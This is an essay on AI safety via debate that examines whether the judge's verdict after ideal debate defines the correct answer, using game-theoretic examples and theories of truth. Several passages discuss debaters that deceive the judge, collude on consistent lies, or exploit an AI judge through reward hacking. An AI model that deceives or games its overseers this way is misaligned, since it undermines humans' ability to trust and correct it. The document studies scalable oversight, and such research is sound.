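# The judge's verdict after ideal debate as a definition of the correct answer

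## How a debate is judged, and what its training aims at

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two systems answer the same question and argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and each system learns to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who then worked at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is an approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give an AI system accurate feedback when its human supervisors lack the skill or time to evaluate its work.

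A system that mastered this game would give the answer that the judge favours after hearing the best possible arguments on both sides. The judge's decision at that point is the ideal verdict. Defining the correct answer as the ideal verdict is an interpretation of the debate proposal. Some of what the inventors of debate wrote can be read that way, but they do not state it.

The reasoning behind the method starts from easier cases. If a person can demonstrate a task, a system can learn it by imitation. If a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, they can score the system's attempts. On harder tasks, people cannot reliably recognise success, because an answer can look good but contain a flaw they miss. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may be spurious, and then something has to point that out too. In an interview,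 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this regress of explanations had long struck him as ridiculous, until the Go program AlphaGo changed his mind. If each layer's job is to find flaws in the one before it, the regress becomes a contest between two players, and machine learning had just proved very good at such contests.

### The rules

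In its simplest version the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

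The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues give the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because human time is expensive, they expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates.

The game differs from a courtroom or a school debating contest in two ways. First, each debater chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, remark that if telling the truth is the winning strategy, ties between strong debaters should be common, because a debater who contradicts a true statement loses. Second, a debater need only refute one of its opponent's points, whereas a speaker in competitive debating is penalized for leaving arguments unanswered. The judge has to accept that one exposed flaw can decide the debate, even when the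 other points sounded good. Irving and colleagues think that judges may find this unintuitive and need explicit instruction, but the rule allows a short debate to stand in for a very large argument.

Optimal play means that each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent. In Go, for example, a novice cannot evaluate a move by a very strong program. But a second copy of the program can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. Whether the opening move was good depends on how the game would go if both sides always found their best replies. Likewise, an opening answer in a debate is good if it survives the best objections, given the best defences. In a few places the 2018 paper refers instead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would do better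 by changing only its own, because in some versions of the game the debaters speak simultaneously or have limited capacity.

Irving and colleagues propose approximating optimal play through self-play, in which a system plays against a copy of itself and gets stronger as its opponent does. They admit that no practical system will reach optimal play. They hope that debaters close to it would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead anyone, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

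After training, the debate is optional. A debater's first move is to state its answer, and a well-trained debater chooses that answer by anticipating objections. The user can therefore stop after the second step and take the answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described two alternatives that are more careful. The system can simulate a thousand debates on the question, with the learned model of the judge deciding each, much as a Go program plays out many games before it moves. Or the user can judge a few debates and learn the reasons along with the answer.

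Later proposals are more inclined to keep using debate after initial training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose training the system by debate throughout its deployment, because a system that reached equilibrium in training may not keep playing its best strategies afterwards.

### A debate about a vacation

The standard example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, one of the debaters, answers Alaska. From that answer alone, the judge can't tell whether a better destination exists. Bob, the other debater, answers Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end here and would already be useful, because Bob could beat any answer except the best one by naming a better destination. Alice could therefore win only by naming the best destination.

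Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not considered this and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again. The 2018 paper ends the example here without naming a winner. In Irving and Askell's retelling, the defender of Alaska can think of nothing more to say, and Bali wins.

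The judge changed their mind twice after the first impression, and only their final opinion determined the reward. Irving and colleagues say the debate should not stop when the judge feels able to decide. After Bob's opening, the judge may have found Bali obvious, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice's reply, the judge may have been just as sure of Alaska, not knowing about expedited service. The debate should continue until it reaches a statement that the human can judge correctly, which they explain as one after which the other debater no longer believes it can change the human's mind, and resigns. This explanation of "correctly" refers to the judge's opinion and whether any further argument would change it, not to any fact about Bali or Alaska.

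The same idea gives a test of whether a debate has worked. By the final statement, further argument should be unconvincing. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side when the debate ends, the method has failed on that question. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement.

The debaters leave out most of what they could say, such as that Bali has nicer beaches or that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through. Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, so she loses if she drops Alaska. This rule would suit human conversation poorly, because both sides should learn as they talk, but it makes sense for debaters who have finished training and already know their best arguments.

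The full reason for an answer is the tree of all points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show. A single debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell sketch another path, in which the defender of Alaska objects that Bali is too hot. The other debater replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The defender says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but it is January, so Bali wins on this path too. A debater who can predict which lines of argument will succeed would have chosen a better one if it existed, so the Alaska defender's loss over passports is evidence that the unexplored lines would have failed too.

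The inference is reliable only if the debaters are strong enough. Irving's own counterexample in the interview is a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. The right reply to "there are no black swans" is to point to that swan. If the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim goes unrefuted, and the judge can't tell from the transcript that a better reply existed.

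### What the reward contains

The debater's reward depends only on whom the judge picks. The judge's instruction contains the word "true", but nothing in the procedure compares an answer with the truth, so a judge who mistakes a falsehood for the most useful true statement rewards the debater who made it. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the debaters train only to win and have no motive to seek truth apart from the human's judgments.

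Irving and colleagues (2018) considered the worry that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. One fix would be to reward both debaters whenever both are honest, but that requires a way to tell honesty from its imitation, and they write that they have "no a priori definition of honesty". Under a shared reward, the two systems could also collude on statements that sound consistent but are all lies. They therefore kept the debate strictly adversarial and relied on Alice to expose the flaws in Bob's arguments.

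The link between winning and truth rests on a conjecture that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving illustrated it with a debate on quantum computing before a judge from outside the field. A debater who misdefines a technical term loses at once, because the opponent can send the judge to an encyclopedia. A liar therefore has to stay close to the truth and depart from it subtly. If the liar claims that quantum computers can solve some class of problems quickly, the honest debater asks for the algorithm. A vague reply looks bad, and an invented algorithm has details, one of which may come down to algebra that the judge can check.

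The debate paper expresses the hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. Irving and Askell state this hope as a hypothesis that optimal play, meaning giving the argument most convincing to a human, "results in true, useful answers to questions". The evidence they had in 2018 and 2019 was slight, as they acknowledged. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, warned that debate is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements, and that humans might be poor judges.

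More recent theory requires that the rules of a debate lead to honest answers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a set of rules and rewards succeeds if the answering system is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium of the resulting game. Buhl and colleagues set a similar requirement, but they also assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, and they exclude questions of value. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for a new set of rules, under which debaters that maximise their win rate reach an equilibrium where they are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in training runs, debate reduced a system's tendency to raise its score with an AI judge without giving better answers. The paper still argues that debaters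 will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, and its own runs used word limits of up to 150 words.

In all these formulations, the equilibrium can fail to produce the correct answer. They would be trivial if "correct" meant "wins under optimal play".

### The answer a person would give without human limits

The same research programme also defines the right answer in terms of human judgment. Irving and Askell take alignment to mean that AI systems reliably do what humans want. They set aside whether some actions are objectively good in a way most people fail to recognise because, they say, nobody can yet train a system towards that kind of goodness. They therefore rely on human opinion, but list reasons why the opinion a person gives when asked is not good enough. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They also lack knowledge. For example, whether an injury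 amounts to malpractice may depend on details of medicine and law that the person doesn't know, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Nor can people think long enough to design, say, the best transit system for a city. Some answers also depend on the practices of a particular community, so how one asks affects whether one gets the right answer.

Irving and Askell write that the right answer is still a meaningful concept in such cases. One could define alignment by the answer the person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as necessary, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. They use the philosophers' name for this, reflective equilibrium, and present debate as an algorithm that tries to approximate it. In the vacation example, one debater brings up the forgotten passport, the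 other brings up the expedited service, and the judge ends up nearer to the opinion of someone who had thought of everything.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the long reflection of a single human is a definition of sorts, but a strange one, because nobody can think for that long or access the result. He wanted something that divides the thinking into parts and can serve as both a definition and a training method. His two candidates were debate and amplification, which breaks a question into easier subquestions.

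Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of processes in which explicit reasoning plays a limited part. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after ideal reflection. They suggest that debate does not need to assume a person's values form a consistent whole, since arguments can persuade a judge who relies on heuristics and emotion. But they say it is not obvious that debate works in that setting. Without that assumption, there may also be no ideal opinion for the judge's decision to approximate.

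Their essay describes any alignment scheme as both an algorithm and "a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned". But their plan for testing debate requires questions whose true answers the experimenters know independently, so that they can check whether the winner told the truth. No such independent source of answers exists for the questions that debate is ultimately meant to settle; if it did, one could train the system on it directly.

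Suppose two perfect debaters argue about the vacation until neither can move the judge any further, and the judge says Bali. On a constitutive reading, "correct" means whatever the judge chooses after ideal debate, so Bali is correct because it won. On an evidential reading, the correct answer already depended on facts such as the weather, passport processing and the traveller's tastes, and the verdict is evidence of what that answer is.

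## Stating the definition exactly

Suppose one debater has committed to answer a and the other to answer b. Let v(a, b) be the probability that the judge picks a when both then argue optimally. An answer a is correct by the ideal verdict if v(a, b) ≥ 1/2 for every rival answer b, meaning that no rival has a better than even chance of beating it. Irving and colleagues give no such formula.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) divides a debate into a phase in which the debaters choose answers and a phase in which they argue. The arguing phase is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see every statement. All optimal strategies in such a game lead to the same expected result, which game theorists call the value of the game. So v(a, b) is a single number, even if there are several equally good ways to argue for a. If a coin toss decides who speaks first and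 the rules otherwise treat the debaters alike, v(a, b) and v(b, a) add to 1.

Choosing an answer is then itself a game, with payoffs v(a, b). An answer meets the definition exactly when a debater who commits to it can expect to win at least half the time, whatever the opponent answers.

The model also contains a function that measures how far each answer is from the truth. Kovařík and Carey need it to ask how wrong the winning answer is, but neither the definition nor the debaters' rewards use it. Without it, the debaters would argue in the same way and the same answer would win, but the model would have no standard for judging whether that answer was wrong.

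### What has to be fixed first

The number v(a, b) means nothing until someone has specified the whole game. The designer has to settle at least seven things:

- The judge. The value depends on how likely this judge is to pick each side after every possible exchange. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several people if one person judges too poorly, but a panel is a different judge and may have a different ideal verdict.
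- The instructions. The designer can, for example, tell the judge to punish a misleading statement even if the result then fails to answer the original question.
- The length, meaning both the number of statements and the size of each.
- The turn order, including who speaks last.
- The permitted statements. One rule of this kind decides whether a debater may change its claim halfway through.
- The checkable facts. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.
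- What the debaters know. Kovařík and Carey let them know everything about the world, but point out that this is doubtful for a question such as which restaurant to visit, where the answer depends on the judge's own preferences.

A human judge may settle several of these at once. A program can stop a debater from repeating a sentence, but a judge is needed to notice when the debater has rephrased an old point.

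The first experiment on debate shows how much the rules can matter when the judge stays the same. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in all. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, with a search program approximating optimal play. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but on 74.4% when the liar could leave its claim open and win with any wrong guess by the judge. Under the looser rule, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

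The length of the debate is hard to set. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter objected that short debates favour answers that short arguments can support. If the task is to write a program, for example, a good design may take a long time to justify, whereas size and speed are easy to demonstrate, so the debaters would write small, fast programs with poor designs. Irving accepted that the bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether it leads to misleading answers or only to less precise ones. Under the definition, though, the small, fast program would be the correct answer for a debate of that length.

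### Two numerical examples

In a debate on the question "Is this bridge safe for lorries?", the yes side can cite an inspection report or a load calculation, and the no side can cite a photograph of a crack or the collapse of a similar bridge. Each side makes one argument, and each cell of the table gives the probability that the judge then says yes.

| | No side: photograph | No side: collapse |
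|---|---|---|
| Yes side: inspection | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Yes side: calculation | 0.6 | 0.55 |

If the yes side cites the inspection, the no side replies with the collapse, and the probability is 0.4. If the yes side cites the calculation, the no side can't lower the probability below 0.55, so the yes side chooses the calculation. If the no side speaks first, it cites the collapse, because citing the photograph would let the yes side reach 0.9. The yes side then answers with the calculation. The value is 0.55 in either order, so the ideal verdict is yes.

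Now suppose the judge finds the collapse slightly more alarming, so that 0.55 becomes 0.45. Both sides still choose the same arguments, but the value is now 0.45 and the ideal verdict is no. The bridge is exactly as strong as before. On the constitutive reading, the correct answer has changed because the judge reacts a little differently to one pair of arguments. On the evidential reading, the bridge was safe or unsafe all along, so one of the two verdicts is wrong.

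The value also depends on how the judge would react to exchanges that never take place. In the original table, optimal debaters never pair the inspection with the collapse. But if the judge's probability for that pair were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the yes side would switch to the inspection and the value would rise to 0.7.

In the next table only the bottom row is different.

| | No side: photograph | No side: collapse |
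|---|---|---|
| Yes side: inspection | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Yes side: calculation | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the yes side speaks first, the no side's best reply to the inspection is the collapse, which gives 0.4, and its best reply to the calculation is the photograph, which gives 0.3. The yes side therefore picks the inspection, and the value is 0.4. If the no side speaks first, the yes side can reach 0.9 against the photograph and 0.8 against the collapse, so the no side picks the collapse and the value is 0.8. With the same judge and arguments, the ideal verdict is no when the yes side speaks first and yes when the no side does.

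In Kovařík and Carey's model, speaking second is never a disadvantage, because the second speaker can adapt to what the first has said. They note that a human judge might instead favour whoever speaks first and frames the issue.

Irving and colleagues propose several remedies. The debaters could speak simultaneously. They could debate once in each order, and the judge could decide who did better overall. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side extra points, as the second player receives in Go. These are all reasonable, but they define different games. In the second table, simultaneous debaters would each choose at random between their two arguments so that the opponent can't exploit the choice, and the value would be 0.6. Tossing a coin for the order also gives 0.6, the average of 0.4 and 0.8, but the match is a coincidence. If the 0.9 were 1.0, the coin toss would still give 0.6,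 while simultaneous play would give about 0.62.

### Several answers, no answer, or no final verdict

Even after the designer has settled every rule, the definition may not pick out exactly one answer. The mildest case is a tie, where the judge is as likely to choose a as b after optimal argument and no other answer beats either. Both are then correct by the ideal verdict. That seems harmless when the question is where to eat and two restaurants are equally good, but it is worse when the question has a single numerical answer.

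Kovařík and Carey prove that such ties can cover a whole range of numbers. They use a simplified game called feature debate, in which the world is a list of features and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge updates by the rules of probability. Debaters are scored on how much closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate than their opponent's is. Suppose the judge would end at 0.4 if the debater arguing for the higher number spoke first, and at 0.8 if it spoke second. If a coin toss decides the order, every answer from 0.4 to 0.8 is optimal. Whatever the true answer is, at least one of these must be wrong by 0.2 or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking a debate by swapping the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

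They also describe a case in which the optimal answer is unique. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, each piece shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Each side then presents its strongest pieces, and their order doesn't affect the result, but the length of the debate still can. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the yes side has two pieces of strength 2, and the no side has six pieces of strength 1. With two arguments each, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, or about an 88% probability of yes. With six arguments each, the yes side runs out of evidence and must fill its remaining turns with irrelevant facts, so the total is 4 − 6 = −2, or about 12%. Each length gives a unique answer, but only the longer debate includes all the evidence.

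There may also be no undefeated answer. Suppose someone is choosing between flats A, B and C and cares equally about rent, size and the journey to work. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on the journey. After hearing all the arguments, the judge prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three points. A then beats B on rent and the journey, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and the journey. Every answer loses to some rival, so none is correct by the ideal verdict.

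This example still has an optimal strategy, which is to name each flat with equal probability. One could redefine the target as this random choice, but that would be an odd "correct answer" to "Which flat should I take?" The second debater always wins if it hears the first one's answer before choosing its own. The claim that two-round debate finds the best vacation therefore holds only if the judge's pairwise preferences fit into a single ranking.

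This cannot happen on a yes-or-no question with a balanced speaking order. The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one answer reaches 1/2. But with infinitely many possible answers, the definition can fail even without a cycle. For example, if the task is to name a number and the judge prefers the larger of any two, every answer loses to a larger one.

The definition can also fail because the verdict depends on where the debate stops. Each fixed length may have a clear winner, but the winner may change each time the designer allows one more statement. Irving and colleagues count this as a failure of the method.

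Kovařík and Carey construct a case in which new facts keep reversing the judge's conclusion even though the judge makes no error in reasoning. The question is whether an odd number of the features on a list are switched on. All of them are on, but the judge has good reason to think that almost every feature is off. When a debater reveals one that is on, the judge concludes that it is probably the only one and is confident that the number is odd. When a debater reveals another, the judge becomes confident that the number is even, and each further feature revealed reverses the conclusion again.

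Whoever speaks last in this debate can choose the answer. If the judge already agrees with them, they reveal something irrelevant; otherwise, they reveal one more feature that is on. Adding one statement to the debate therefore changes who speaks last and who wins. The verdict eventually stops flipping here, because the list is finite and a debater with enough turns can reveal all of it. If there were always another relevant consideration, lengthening the debate would never settle the verdict. One could then stop at an arbitrary point and accept the verdict reached there, or say that the question has no ideal verdict.

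### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues support the debate proposal with a theorem about computation. In place of the human it uses a judge H that follows a fixed procedure and always gives the same output, yes or no, for the same debate. Alice wants the judge to say yes and Bob wants the judge to say no. Alice can force a yes on question q if the following formula is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

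The quantifier ∃ means "there exists" and the quantifier ∀ means "for every". The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. The quantifiers alternate because the debaters take turns. The formula describes the same kind of optimal play as the bridge tables, except that every probability is now 0 or 1. The order of the quantifiers matters for the same reason that the speaking order did. The claim that Alice has one statement that works against every reply is stronger than the claim that she could answer each of Bob's statements if he spoke first.

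PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The computer's time is unlimited. The class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and many problems that no known method can solve in a practical amount of time. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge for whom optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answers. The judge needs only polynomial time, which is how theorists usually define feasible computation.

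One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim in two, so she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again challenges the second count. Alice says there is one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She picks 15. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge. The judge has only added some small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. Each time the range doubles, the debate needs only one more round, so even an enormous range leads to a short debate.

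The theorem allows the number of statements to grow with the question and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. For a fixed number of rounds, Irving and colleagues obtain only a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of smaller classes inside PSPACE. When the debaters' computing power is limited, it is less clear what counts as optimal play, and recent proposals use different standards. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* covers almost all questions, so the equilibrium answer to any single question may still be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes that guarantee as a Stackelberg condition, meaning that for each dishonest strategy there is a strategy that beats it, but the winning reply may depend on the lie in complicated ways. Its own protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that a debater does well to follow whatever its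 opponent does, for each individual question in the class it covers. This fits a definition of the correct answer better, because v(a, b) ≥ 1/2 is also a condition on a single question.

In the theorem, the judge is chosen to fit the problem. The proof relies on an established result that every problem in PSPACE has a formula of the kind above, for some suitable H, and uses that H as the judge. It does not show that debate in front of any given person leads to the truth. For example, a judge who always says yes is fast enough, but the ideal verdict is then yes on every question, even though the debaters play optimally. The theorem is still true, because it claims only that a better judge exists for each problem.

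Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make this order explicit in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They begin with a function f that already gives the correct answer for every input. A debate decides f if the honest side can always force the correct answer before a suitable verifier, their term for the judge. They also observe that the verifier determines f, because one can work out who would win by going through all the possible moves. Any fixed judge of this mechanical kind, even one that always says yes, therefore has an ideal verdict on every yes-or-no question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge whose ideal verdicts are all correct, but it doesn't follow that a particular human's are.

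Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments are "analogies only", but they think the theorem indicates a threshold of judging ability above which the strength of the debaters is in practice the only limit. They leave open whether humans are above it. A threshold makes sense for formal problems, because every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a question about logical formulas with alternating quantifiers. One judge who can evaluate such formulas once the debaters have filled in the variables would be enough for the whole class. But nobody knows how to translate a question such as where to go on vacation into such a formula.

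Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such a judge needs to do very little. One debater writes out every step of the verifier's computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the verifier needs to read about 20 bits. This works because both debaters know exactly how the verifier reaches its decisions and can show where a step departs from the procedure. They leave open what happens when the verifier is opaque, as a large language model is, and how the amount of work changes when the debate has to consult human values.

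## Factual questions: is an answer right because the judge would endorse it?

If the judge's verdict after ideal debate were right on every factual question, people who hold the constitutive and evidential readings would agree on every answer but disagree about what made it right. Plato's *Euthyphro* describes a disagreement of this kind. Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that the gods love an action if and only if it is pious. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the action pious, while Socrates thinks the action is pious because of what it is like, and that the gods love it for that reason.

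The philosopher Crispin Wright gave the question its modern form in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he replaced the gods with a person who judges under good conditions and piety with any quality, then asked whether the person's best judgments determine which things have that quality or only track it. The constitutive reading of debate corresponds to Euthyphro's answer, with the judge in place of the gods, and the evidential reading corresponds to Socrates's.

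### Jokes, colours and shapes

Euthyphro's answer is plausible for some qualities, such as being funny. If nobody would laugh at a joke, however well someone told it and however good the audience's mood, the joke isn't funny. It would be odd to say that it is funny but everyone has failed to notice. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent, because whether a thing has them depends on how suitable people would respond to it in suitable conditions.

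Colour is the standard example. Wright imagines an attentive observer with normal eyesight who has the object in full view, in the light one finds outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. In these conditions, the object is red if and only if the observer judges that it is. That much is compatible with Socrates's answer, since good eyes in good light might simply detect a colour that was there anyway. Wright therefore sets four requirements for saying that the judgments determine the colour:

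- Anyone who understands the concept of red can know that judgment and colour go together, without doing experiments.
- The description of the good conditions has real content. "Whatever conditions make the judgment right" would make the link trivial.
- The conditions do not presuppose any facts about the object's colour.
- Nothing else explains the match. People's judgments about whether they are in pain also match the facts, but that is because they feel their pains directly, and not because judging creates the pain.

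Wright thinks colour meets all four requirements and shape does not. If a tile's measured sides and angles conflict with how square it looks, the measurements determine whether it is square. Careful looking and careful measuring usually agree, but people know this only from experience.

By these standards, the ideal verdict on a factual question is more like a judgment of shape. Irving and colleagues write that it is an empirical matter whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any particular setting. If it takes experiments to show that debate winners tend to be right, nobody can know this just by understanding the word "right".

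The rules of debate also depend on facts of the kind that the verdict is meant to settle. When a question concerns something too large to show the judge, such as a huge image or the whole internet, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it. They add that debate works only if the part revealed cannot be a lie. This requires that what the image or webpage contains is already a fact before the judge decides anything. The verdict therefore can't make an answer correct, at least for questions about those contents.

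### Truth as ideal agreement

Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to explain truth in general, not only truths about colour or humour, by what people would believe in better circumstances. Their theories are the most similar to the constitutive reading, though they differ in how they assume the people who judge are improved.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth by what inquiry would conclude if it went on long enough. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he wrote that by the truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is the speed of light, which investigators study by different methods, such as observing the transits of Venus or the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first but converge as each investigator improves their method. No particular group's opinion counts as the truth on this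 view. Peirce allows that humans might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as they exist, but the true opinion would still be the one that some later species would reach if it investigated far enough.

One version of Peirce's text calls this convergence a "great law" and another a "great hope". A law would mean inquiry is bound to reach agreement, whereas a hope only gives people a reason to keep inquiring. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, notes that philosophers now attach Peirce's name to the more cautious view that truth is what investigators would agree on if they could reach an ideal limit of inquiry, even if they never will. He is unsure whether Peirce ever held this view.

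In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability", meaning that a true statement is one that would be justified under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface. Nobody can attain them, or even be certain of having come close. He offered this account of truth as an informal explanation, not a formal definition.

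Many readers took Putnam to mean that a single set of conditions would be ideal for answering every question. In 1990 he replied that he had never thought this. For the statement "there is a chair in my study", the ideal conditions are to be looking around the study with the light on, sober and with good eyesight. He argued that no conditions could be ideal for all questions, because verifying one statement can make it impossible to verify another.

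By the early 1990s Putnam had given up the theory in this form too. In lectures he published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury had acquitted a century earlier of killing her father and stepmother with an axe. People may never be able to establish whether she did it, but they understand what it would be for her to have done it. If the statement that she did it is true, it is true because she killed them. Putnam saw nothing mysterious in this, since nobody ever supposed that every killer can be identified.

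Jürgen Habermas idealized the discussion itself. *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* (Ueda, 2020) summarises his 1973 consensus theory as holding that a factual statement is true if and only if its claim to truth is justified in a discourse, a dialogue in which people question the claim directly and ask for its justification. Everyone must have an equal chance to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications, according to a lecture summary, *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces this ideal to his early work on the salons, where he looked for critical discussion among equals, free of social and economic pressure.

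By 1999 Habermas held that truth "transcends justification". As Ueda explains, people justify a statement at a particular time and place, and even the best justification can turn out to be wrong, but truth does not vary with time or place. If agreement made a statement true, a new argument that broke the agreement would make the statement false, even though nothing it describes had changed.

Debate looks most like Habermas's theory, because both rely on an ideal exchange of arguments. But his participants cooperate as equals, whereas debaters are opponents who may know far more than the judge. Defining the correct answer by the ideal verdict also involves less idealization than any of these theories. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly, but the judge has only ordinary abilities and sees only the evidence that the protocol lets the debaters show. Peirce can appeal to a billion more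 years of research, while a debater has a fixed number of short statements. The constitutive reading therefore faces the difficulties that led Putnam and Habermas to change their minds, and its defenders have fewer ways to answer them.

### A count, a coin and a murder

In the earlier debate about how many primes there are below 16, a careful judge ends up with six, which is correct on both readings. But suppose another judge is convinced that 15 is prime and no argument can change their mind. Their ideal verdict is seven, so on the constitutive reading the correct answer is seven for this judge and six for the first. It's harmless for the correct answer to vary between judges when they disagree about a joke, but not when they disagree about a number, because 15 objects make three rows of five whatever a judge believes. The careful judge says six because there are six primes below 16, so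 the verdict isn't what makes the answer correct.

Suppose a coin landed under a cup and someone later pocketed it, but nobody recorded how it landed. Even if both debaters knew the result, they would have no evidence to show the judge. A judge with no leaning would pick heads half the time and tails half the time, so both answers would satisfy the definition of the correct answer, although the coin landed only one way. If the judge slightly favored heads and picked it 51% of the time, "heads" would be the only correct answer under this definition, both for this coin and for every other unrecorded toss, although about half of those tosses landed tails.

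The Borden case is different because a lot of evidence remains. Suppose that after the best arguments on both sides, the judge has a 70% chance of deciding that Lizzie Borden did it. That may be a sensible verdict on the evidence. But suppose somebody burned a letter in 1893 that would have made the judge decide she didn't. On the constitutive reading, the correct answer to who killed the Bordens depends on whether the letter survived, so burning it would have changed who the murderer was.

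Peirce anticipated objections about forgotten facts of history and lost books. He replied that it is "unphilosophical to suppose" that a question with a clear meaning would stay unanswered if people carried investigation far enough. A few years earlier, he pointed out, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This reply helps Peirce somewhat with the Borden case, since a new document or forensic method could always turn up. It doesn't help the ideal verdict, because a debate works only with the evidence at hand.

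The argument from the coin runs as follows:

1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. Nothing the debaters could say or show would reveal which.
3. So the ideal verdict would be the same whichever way the coin had landed.
4. If being correct consisted in winning the ideal verdict, then the correct answer would also be the same either way.
5. But the correct answer is not the same either way, because "heads" is correct only if the coin landed heads.
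6. So being correct does not consist in winning the ideal verdict.

Someone who holds the constitutive reading could respond by denying that the coin definitely landed heads or tails, so that the question has no correct answer. Wright credits Michael Dummett with the observation that anyone who ties truth to what people could find out has no guarantee that every statement is either true or false. But a person who had lifted the cup would have seen heads or tails, and it is hard to believe that the way the coin was lying depended on whether anyone looked. The definition would also need changing, because it currently makes both answers correct, or else whichever one the judge happens to like.

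Another way is to improve the judge's position until something does reveal the answer. Wright does this with Putnam's example, suggesting that a sufficiently good position for judging whether Lizzie Borden was guilty might be that of a witness in the house, or of Lizzie herself. People today need not be able to get into that position, so truth can depend on what a well-placed person would believe even if nobody can find it out. For debate, this would mean defining the correct answer as the verdict of a judge who had watched the coin land. That definition gives the right answer, but such a judge doesn't need a debate.

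Someone who asks whether the coin landed heads wants to know about the coin. One could stipulate that "correct" is a technical term meaning only "wins the ideal verdict", and no example can refute a stipulation. But an answer that is correct only in that sense doesn't tell the person how the coin landed.

### When holding the debate changes the answer

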